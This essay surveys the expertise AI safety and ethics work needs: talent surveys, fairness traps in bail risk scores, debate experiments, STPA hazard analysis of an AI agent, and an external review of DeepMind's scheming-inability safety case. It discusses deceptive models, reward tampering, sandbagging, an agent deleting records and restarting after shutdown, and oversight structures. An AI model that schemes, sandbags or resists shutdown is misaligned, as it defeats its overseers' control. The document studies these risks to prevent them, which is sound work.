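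Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, similarly argues that security mindset matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. Someone with only ordinary paranoia who is building a simple internet device can look up how other people protect theirs.

If this skill is both essential and rare, safety teams ought to be competing for people who have it. In 2024 they mostly weren't. MATS, a training programme whose graduates often go on to safety teams, held 31 interviews that winter and spring for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In them yams, Jones and colleagues spoke anonymously to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They describe three types of people:

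- **Connectors** are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments. They can usually run experiments themselves, but they choose them on the basis of their own theoretical picture of the problem.
- **Iterators** are strong experimenters. They get results quickly, learn from them and adjust what they do next.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects or communicating.

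| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical safety groups (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical safety groups (10–30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors come closest to being skilled at framing problems, and few organisations wanted more of them. The companies' safety teams had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine-learning background to work through it. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as fast and productive engineers. They sound much like good capability researchers, which is the best evidence against a sharp divide between the two kinds of expertise.

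This evidence is weaker than it first looks. One reader commented that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Small safety groups mostly exist to pursue one connector's idea, so they already have their connector. In the same discussion, a co-author of the study said that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Interviewees would want that mix if framing problems were unimportant, but also if it were essential and one person could do it for fifty others. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for a different reason, saying that the team most needed managers and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers.

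Demand has shifted a little since then. MATS held 23 more interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, the resulting update, reports that organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but that most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over running experiments. If they are right, people will soon do the least work in the part of alignment research that most resembles capability work. Ryan Kidd, who managed the 2024 project, put more weight on amplifiers on the podcast Into AI Safety, about 18 months after the project was published. He called recruiting them the low-hanging fruit.

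The update also says that leading AI companies separate safety research from building its results into products. An engineer who makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and has to work in a huge existing codebase. Companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. Capability experience is close to a requirement for this part of safety work.

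### The trouble with too much theory

The FAR.AI interviews give a reason to be wary of people who are good at framing problems but rarely run experiments. Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the AI safety movement had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments. Alex Turner gave the example of a claim, which he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that reinforcement learning inherently trains an AI to maximise its reward and so leads it to tamper with the reward signal. Turner said some systems might turn out this way, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it. Someone who had trained many such systems might have been quicker to doubt the claim.

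Eight interviewees also called the field too insular. One result was that researchers published much of their work on their own forums, with less peer review than a journal would give it. Several people criticised MIRI in particular, and McLean couldn't find anyone there available to answer. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's approach. He said a few years earlier there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

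The same group valued the habit of looking for hidden failures. Six interviewees said the safety field could help prevent disaster by spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers, which assumes that developers can learn that mindset. Adam Gleave, who disliked long abstract arguments, thought the field was useful because it kept noticing problems before there was obvious evidence for them. These views are compatible, because you can suspect a failure that nobody has seen and then run an experiment to check, as the CoinRun researchers did.

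### Whether people can learn it in months

Schneier wasn't sure how much of the security mindset is innate, but he suspected that it is far harder to teach than cryptography. He wrote about it because Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it to undergraduates at the University of Washington by having them write security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could have driven it away. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* sets a similar exercise, with at least one observation required in each half of the term. Practice at spotting everyday security flaws doesn't guarantee that someone can spot a flaw in a training run.

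Yudkowsky thinks training helps with ordinary paranoia. One professor, for example, asked students on an exam for the first 100 digits of pi, so that they had to find a way to cheat. For the deeper skill, MIRI's dialogue offers only an exercise in which you write down the facts on which you base your belief that a system is safe, then ask whether you really believe each one. The expert in the dialogue says this probably won't work.

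The MATS interviews give some idea of how long it takes to learn these skills. An iterator from outside the field may need six months or more to get up to speed. Connectors usually need years before they can contribute meaningfully, according to yams and colleagues, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it and arguing about it with others who do. MATS has only ten weeks for research, so it prefers applicants who are already 90% of the way there. These are recruiters' estimates, but they suggest that a good capability researcher could run useful alignment experiments within a year and would need several more years to become good at choosing them.

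Working on capabilities may also teach habits that a safety researcher has to unlearn. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published eleven anonymous replies in *Anonymous advice*. One expert had noticed that people at capability labs tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another warned that someone could lose their concern about AI risk without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. But the optimism at these labs may instead arise because optimists are more willing to work there, or because staff have learned something true. A third expert expected some of today's capability fields to become important to safety.

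A milder possibility is that one person can have both habits but can't use them at the same time. Emmett Shear, a programmer who also handled security at the company he had founded, wrote in a comment on Schneier's essay that he couldn't build things and break them on the same day. If other people are like him, a company could have the same engineers do both jobs on different days.

### The parts without a score

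Much alignment work does aim to improve a score. Researchers can measure how often jailbreaks succeed or a model flatters users, and how many planted behaviours an auditing tool finds. The case for a distinct skill is weak on problems like these, apart from the skill of checking that the score measures the right thing.

The argument is much stronger for deception. Hubinger told McLean that a developer can change the training method to try to make a deceptive model less likely, and the change may have a large effect. But if nobody can recognise a deceptive model, nobody knows whether the change helped or hurt. He therefore thought researchers have to learn to read a model's internal workings. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more work on testing models from the outside, which she thought might provide up to 85% of what's needed, while work on the internals did not yet have a good definition of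 success.

Researchers also have no score for whether a method that works on today's models will work on models whose answers people can't check, or for whether they are worrying about the right failure. People working on these questions need to know enough machine learning to run the experiments, but they also have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result. If they produce a reliable test, much of the remaining work becomes the kind that capability researchers already do well.

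## What ethics and societal-harm work requires

Computer scientists have published many mathematical definitions of unfairness, and an engineer can calculate most of them in an afternoon. But many researchers think engineers can't do ethics and societal-harm work alone, because much of the harm happens outside the model, when people act on its output.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues made this argument about their own field, which tries to build fairness into machine learning. Computer science students learn early to treat a program as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and to ignore whatever surrounds it. This habit, called abstraction, lets one piece of code work in many places. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, so nobody can find it by looking only at the software.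 They describe five mistakes, or "traps", that people make when they look for it there.

### A risk score in a bail court

The main example is software that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date. A judge sees the score at an early hearing, then decides whether to release the person, set bail or keep them in jail until trial.

The framing trap is to check the software and leave out the judge. Imagine that a company tries its tool on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, all of whom would have come to court. The tool wrongly recommends jail for 100 people in each group, so the company advertises it as fair. In court, judges follow every recommendation to jail someone, but they overrule some recommendations to release: 5% of them for white defendants and 15% for Black defendants. The numbers of people wrongly jailed are then

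$$\text{white: } 100 + 0.05 \times 900 = 145 \qquad \text{Black: } 100 + 0.15 \times 900 = 235$$

The tool's own error rate is still 10% for both groups, and the company's claim about it is still true. An engineer could calculate the gap from the judges' decisions, but she would have to think to ask for them. Closing the gap would take someone who understands why the judges overrule the tool.

The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, had different error rates for different racial groups. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group.

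A tool's flags can be equally reliable in two groups even though it wrongly flags people more often in one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%), and 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, the tool cannot be equal on all three measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

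Mathematics shows that somebody has to choose, but the right choice depends on how mistakes affect people. At a bail hearing, wrongly flagging someone as high-risk keeps them locked up. In a first screening of CVs, letting the wrong person through makes a little extra work for the employer, as Selbst and colleagues point out, while a mistaken rejection ends the applicant's chances.

The law also complicates this work because whether a decision is legal often depends on how it was made. Under a US guideline, regulators suspect discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. An engineer can program this rule, but it covers only the first step. The employer can then argue that its test is relevant to the job and necessary, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

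The portability trap is moving a tool to a place where its assumptions don't hold, such as from hiring to bail, or just from one court to another. This is hard to avoid with general-purpose chatbots, because the company that trains one can't know about every office, school and clinic that will use it. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people react to a new tool. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire, with questions such as how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and defendants have an obvious reason to lie.

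The solutionism trap is assuming the answer must be software. If people miss court because they are poor, paying their bus fare might do more good than giving them a risk score. A county could also release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default.

Selbst and colleagues admit that designers can't account for every social circumstance, and ask them to include at least one human or institutional element in what they model. They also want designers to compare a tool with existing human decisions, because judges without a score can be biased too. They think a technical researcher can either learn about the courts herself or work with someone who knows them. Their argument supports the claim that this work takes more than engineering knowledge, but doesn't show that engineers can't acquire the rest.

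### Three kinds of outside knowledge

People who say that engineers need outside help may mean help from social scientists, from experts in the field where people will use the system, or from the people it affects. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where all three might have helped. A data scientist at a large technology company was analysing speech recordings and found some unintelligible. A co-worker said they most likely came from users with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left those recordings out.

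A speech therapist could probably have said whether the problem was a speech disability or a bad microphone. A social scientist might have asked whether the company would learn about the consequences, since people who can't use a voice product can't report problems through it. Someone with a speech disability could have explained what she wanted from the product and when she gave up on it.

Social science can offer a plausible explanation for almost any outcome. Selbst and colleagues, for example, say that judges might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. A designer who has read both explanations still doesn't know what the judges in her county will do. A competent statistician could find out by running a pilot study. But someone first has to realise that judges' reactions are worth measuring, and a social scientist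 is more likely to.

Experts in a field tend to share its blind spots. Bail judges know a great deal about bail, but people wanted risk scores partly because they worried that judges and probation officers made biased decisions. Cost is also a problem, because although the maker of a court tool can hire a former judge, the maker of a general chatbot would need experts in almost everything.

People affected by a system know things about it that nobody else does, but one person can't speak for a whole group. A manager whom Moharana and colleagues interviewed said her team aims for 10% of its research participants to have a disability. In a study with 20 participants, that means two people represent every kind of disability. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may listen mainly to groups they already know, and companies may do the same. Both problems are reasons to talk to more people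 and generalise carefully, rather than to talk to nobody.

### Finding someone who knows both

Moharana and colleagues interviewed 25 of their coworkers for an hour each. The interviewees included data scientists, safety analysts, product managers, engineers and people who study how customers use products. All had experience with AI, and 12 had also worked on accessibility, which means making products usable by disabled people.

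Interviewees had trouble finding anyone who knew both subjects. One engineering manager, whose team was using AI to make communication more accessible, didn't know what a good set of training data looked like or how balanced it should be. He wanted a machine-learning specialist who cared about accessibility and would tell the team when it was wrong, rather than defer to "the accessibility folks". He found enough such people for his project but doubted that this approach would work on a larger scale.

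Other interviewees had found an expert and then lost access to them. One manager had lined up an accessibility specialist from a related project, but a reorganisation and layoffs ended the arrangement. A product manager with more than ten years at the company said central experts used to hold office hours, but teams now got tools and templates to use by themselves. A safety analyst said that a year earlier she could have named the person to ask. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta presumably lost contacts in the same way when those companies closed ethics teams.

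One manager filled the gap herself. She wrote accessibility into her product's requirements, borrowed testers from another team and kept reminding everyone for about six months, until the company created a formal role. She suspected people were tired of hearing her "banging on about accessibility".

The study covers one company and usually includes only one person per team. The researchers advertised partly in accessibility discussion groups, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. The study can't show how common these problems are or whether they made the products worse. But many of these employees knew they needed help and had no one to ask, which shows that hiring specialists isn't enough if their colleagues can't find them.

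### Why alignment may need social scientists too

The people who train AI systems also have to understand the people whose judgements they use for training. Irving and Askell made this argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when both worked at OpenAI. Methods like RLHF work only if people give good answers about what is better or worse. People may answer badly because they are biased, lack knowledge or can't think the question through. To find out how badly people answer, and whether training them helps, someone has to run careful experiments on people. Irving and Askell thought a background in machine learning wasn't enough for this.

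Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that the honest side can expose the other's lies. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would bring out the truth if the judge's ability was above some threshold, but that below it, debate would reward whichever system was better at exploiting the judge's prejudices. Nobody knew whether people were above that threshold. AI systems couldn't yet hold a real debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters.

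Their informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In one game, two players saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and one lied about it to a judge who couldn't see it. At the end, each player could show the judge a single pixel. The honest player usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar struggles to invent details that fast and an AI might not.

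In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the dishonest expert. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't noticed. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly.

Irving and Askell announced in 2019 that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers. Such jobs remained rare for the next few years, and they were a much better fit for psychologists who could program than for anthropologists. The experiments went ahead at New York University, where Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

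Public money now helps fund this research. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million with several backers, awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025, and AISI invites applications from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda starts with the systematic errors people make when they supervise AI. Language models can now debate, so experimenters no longer need people to stand in for them, but they still need to know how well people judge the debates.

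Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" who were good at weighing arguments about many subjects. They didn't assume that subject experts would be the best judges, and cited evidence that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts. Moral philosophers seem the obvious candidates to judge moral questions.

### Whether ethicists know better

Philosophers have often denied that they are moral experts. C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer, prominent 20th-century British philosophers, thought it wasn't their job to tell people what to do. Broad said that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong.

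Peter Singer replied in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that meaning well isn't enough to know what to do, because you also have to gather the facts, decide which of them matter, combine them with your moral views and watch for your own bias. Moral philosophers, he said, have practice at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can think about these questions full-time. He thought it would be surprising if they didn't reach sound conclusions more often than other people, and that if they didn't, one might wonder whether moral philosophy was worthwhile.

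One objection is that nobody can check whether an ethicist's advice is right. A company can test a virologist's advice in a laboratory, but no experiment shows whether a chatbot ought to help a user write a cruel but truthful letter to his mother. Philosophers also disagree about basic principles, so a company that wants a particular answer can probably find a qualified person who will give it. Singer could respond that other people can inspect an ethicist's arguments and see when she has found a contradiction, even if they can't test her conclusions.

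Another objection is that some moral choices belong to the public. Selbst and colleagues argue that people in a free society decide through politics what fairness means, and keep changing their answer. Even an ethicist with excellent judgement has no special right to decide that for everyone who uses a product.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, two American philosophers, tested something simpler, which was whether ethicists behave any better than other people. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) they surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against actual behaviour. The ethicists didn't behave clearly better on any of them. The results on meat are the most striking:

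| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists held stricter views than the other philosophers but ate about as much meat. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and got much the same result, except that the ethicists reported eating less meat. Before either survey, Schwitzgebel had found that obscure contemporary ethics books, which mostly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

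This isn't evidence that ethicists judge badly, since a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. A 2012 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman is more damaging to Singer's case because it tested judgement. The order in which philosophers read moral puzzles changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. But ethics teaching can have some effect on behaviour. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer himself reported that after students discussed the ethics of eating meat in class, the share of their campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. The share didn't change among students who discussed charity instead.

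A company can reasonably hire an ethicist to find weak arguments and missing considerations. A product manager might defend the model that ranks older job applicants near the bottom by saying that it only reflects what employers want. An ethicist should quickly see that this doesn't excuse the model if what employers want is unfair. She could also separate the complaint that the model treats older people differently from the complaint that they end up without work, since the two may need different remedies. But she probably doesn't know how recruiters use the ranking, so the company also needs somebody who has studied recruiters or worked as one.

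It would be a mistake to hire a philosopher as the company's conscience. Schwitzgebel and Rust's results give no reason to expect that she will be more honest than her colleagues or quicker to object when a launch date is close. If the company wants objections to count, it has to give someone the authority to act on them, and that person needn't be a philosopher. Askell, a philosopher, went on to lead work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Her career shows that an AI company can use philosophical training in technical work, though it doesn't show whether her moral judgements are better than anyone else's.

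### Two literatures that rarely meet

Askell's move between ethics and alignment is unusual, at least judging by what researchers publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, using "safety" in the narrower sense that excludes ethics. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so those papers came from an existing collection, supplemented with work from 35 laboratories and individual authors.

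They compared the words each field used and sorted the papers by hand according to the risks and remedies they discussed. A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales as "disengaged".

| Type of paper | Engagement | Combination | Papers |
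|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |

About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Outright rejection of the other field was rare, but more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers. Some ethics papers argued, for example, that talk of future catastrophe hides the harm that AI already does.

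Safety and ethics researchers both worry that nobody can explain a model's decisions, that benchmarks don't measure what people claim, and that regulation is too weak. Their work overlaps most directly in studying how to teach a system human values. A safety researcher may work on the method for learning values, while an ethics researcher asks whose values the system should learn.

Their other concerns differ a lot. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparities, facial recognition and people's lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Self-improving AI systems and outsiders tampering with a system's reward signal came up mostly in the safety papers. Safety researchers almost never involved the affected public in design, and ethics researchers rarely examined a model's internal workings. This difference in methods is decent evidence that the two fields currently train people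 differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how much of the tension comes from the academic disciplines each field draws on.

The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds. A paper on how a robot copes with noisy sensors counts as disengaged even though its author has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The scoring is also somewhat unreliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the language model's scores was only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

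The separation matters more inside a company, where both kinds of work affect the same product. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other. They cite an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. Moharana and colleagues interviewed a safety analyst who had come across a similar conflict in a feature that describes images to blind users. A safety filter blocked descriptions of pornography, so blind users couldn't learn what was in pictures that sighted users could see. The analyst, who had experience of both responsible AI and accessibility, thought the company should go against its own policy, whereas someone who thought only about inappropriate content would have said the filter was working.

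## What safety engineers and risk specialists from other fields bring

A filter kept blind users from learning what was in a picture while working as designed. Engineers who work on aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have spent decades studying accidents in which every part works as designed, and they have developed methods for finding the causes in advance. Some of them think AI companies need these methods, and that people don't learn them by training neural networks or studying ethics.

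The companies' safety policies give this claim some support. By 2025 all the leading AI companies had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but as Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, they didn't describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. A threshold only helps with a danger that somebody has already thought of. The companies may do more than they publish.

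### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older safety methods examine a system part by part. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, engineers list the parts of a machine or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effect would be, how likely its cause is and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores. On a bicycle, a worn brake cable might score 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 and a sticking bell 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, so the engineers deal with the cable first.

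This can miss accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and it responded to a false signal by shutting off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

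### System-theoretic process analysis, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleague John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. NASA, the nuclear industry and aviation have used it, and MIT lists a recent report that applies it to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, a team or a program) gives commands and gets feedback about their effects. If the feedback is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give a disastrous command, as the lander's controller did.

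Suppose a company lets an AI agent reorganise and edit its shared files. Analysts begin by identifying the losses, which are the outcomes stakeholders most want to avoid. The company might permanently lose its customer records, or its staff might lose control of the files.

They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the agent can change files faster than anyone can check or reverse the changes. The company must be able to do something about a hazard, so "the agent can send files outside the company" counts, but "a competitor wants our records" doesn't.

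The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The safety team sets the agent's permissions and can shut it down, an employee gives it tasks, and the agent edits the files. The employee reads the agent's summaries, and the safety team gets logs and alerts. Just drawing this structure may reveal a gap, such as nobody telling the safety team when an employee gives the agent access to another folder.

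For each command in the drawing, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, and for the shutdown command they might look like this:

- The safety team doesn't give the command although the agent is deleting records.
- The team gives it at a bad moment, when the agent has moved half of a linked set of files.
- The team gives it too late, after the records have gone.
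- The shutdown doesn't last long enough, and the agent restarts before anyone has fixed the problem.

Finally, they look for causes. The shutdown might come too late because the alert sat in a queue all weekend, or because the person on duty saw it at once but needed approval from a manager who was asleep. Each cause leads to a requirement. The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without approval, and deleted files must stay recoverable for 30 days. A machine-learning engineer could easily have thought of both requirements. STPA's advantage is that it requires someone to ask these questions about every command, including routine ones.

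Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did a fuller analysis of a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They listed six losses and eight hazards. One of the unsafe commands they identified was also a shutdown that came too late, which they traced to slow approval procedures and to signals that arrived late or not at all. Using a related method on published safety policies and regulations, they found somebody with the authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it. The companies may have such a person without saying so. They stress that they haven't confirmed that any of these hazards occur in practice, which would require the companies' own data.

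### Trying the methods on machine-learning systems

Most people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI haven't been trained in these methods. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 of them at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The interviewees were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples, then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

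The interviewees strongly agreed that the methods would give their work a structure it lacked, but many were less hopeful that their companies would adopt them. One product manager said the methods were so different from the engineering culture that a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change people's roles over time. Others said product teams cared about launches and would see the analysis as a delay. The interviewees had just heard of STPA, so their first impressions are better evidence about the companies than about the method.

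In a second study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods themselves on a program that turns text into images. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight industry experts to learn how people build and use such programs. Each method produced a list of 22 possible problems for the stage at which a company prepares the training data.

Some problems were on both lists, such as the risk that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the program might serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers didn't know of anyone who had pointed this out before. Only STPA led them to problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Someone who tested the finished model might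 notice that a filter was missing, but wouldn't learn why.

Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, which is little time by the standards of AI development. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, so experts might have found more. But the researchers didn't compare their lists with what a similar group would have found by brainstorming for 12 hours, and listing many possible problems doesn't by itself make a product safer.

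### The review of DeepMind's safety case

STPA helps engineers find hazards. To show that they have dealt with those hazards, engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for instance that a signalling system won't let two trains onto the same stretch of track. The engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. Reviewers then look for reasons to doubt a claim or the step from one claim to the next.

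In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Let *H* mean that the model could cause severe harm, *S* that it is as good at stealth as the most skilled people, and *A* that it has basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind's argument was then

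$$H \Rightarrow (S \text{ and } A), \qquad (\text{not } S) \text{ or } (\text{not } A), \qquad \text{therefore not } H$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and a comparison with human employees, and the second with tests of the model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by a team of six from outside the company, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. Between them they had expertise in safety assurance (including for AI), AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They expect most successful review teams to need a similar mix. They think the most experienced member should lead, ideally someone who has used safety cases before.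 Depending on the case, the other members might include a safety engineer from another industry, someone who models AI risks or someone who builds evaluations.

At the start, each member read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Members with more experience in AI, evaluations and safety assurance were better at spotting problems immediately. This is informal evidence from six people, and it doesn't separate the value of knowing AI from the value of knowing safety engineering.

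Many of the weaknesses the reviewers found were missing definitions. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have when deployed. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

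The reviewers also challenged the first premise, DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody was being stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

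On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Many of the abilities that DeepMind needed the model to lack also make a product more useful, so the company's own developers were working to improve them. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what future behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

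Safety engineers and risk specialists from other fields didn't consider tests of a finished model sufficient. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, a manufacturer also has to show that its organisation and development process are sound. DeepMind's paper had nothing comparable.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. They also judged the paper by the standards for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field. A good machine-learning researcher could have criticised the tests just as well, but the complaints about undefined harms, undefined systems and missing evidence about the organisation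 are more typical of safety engineers.

### Biology and cyberattacks

Safety engineers can work out who should check a model's answers about viruses, but most of them can't judge the answers. One way to estimate the risk of misuse is to divide an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each, and multiply. Suppose an amateur has an 80% chance of completing the first step, a 5% chance at the second and a 50% chance at the third:

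$$0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 = 2\%$$

If a model's advice makes success at the first step certain, the overall chance of success rises only to 2.5%. If it raises the chance of success at the second step from 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 8%. Both answers are correct and useful, so only an evaluator who knows which step beginners usually fail will see that the second is far more dangerous.

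Cybersecurity specialists also have data that they know how to use better than anyone else. Carlucci and colleagues explain that the field has a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of intelligence about real attacks, and that researchers have begun to use both to quantify the risk from AI. Biological attacks are much rarer, so estimates of biological risk from AI depend more on expert judgement.

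Companies can't hire an equivalent specialist for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there is no established way to divide such a disaster into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of whether a model is inclined to cause one.

Specialists in biology or cybersecurity also need help from people who know AI. A virologist who asks a model a few questions and gets poor answers may conclude that it is harmless, even though an experienced evaluator could have got much better answers from it.

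### Systems nobody fully understands

A sceptic can object that all these methods come from industries where engineers know what their machines are for, what they are made of and how they fail. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and its makers can't list its working parts. Some of the practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. One researcher said that a large model's functions are spread through the network, so there are no longer clear boundaries between them. Others asked how either method could work for a system with no defined use.

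That is a serious problem for FMEA, which starts with a list of parts or functions. It is less serious for STPA, because analysts can treat the whole model as one controller that might do something unexpected, then ask what would limit the damage. For example, keeping deleted files for 30 days helps whether the agent deleted them because of a misunderstanding, a bug or a hidden goal.

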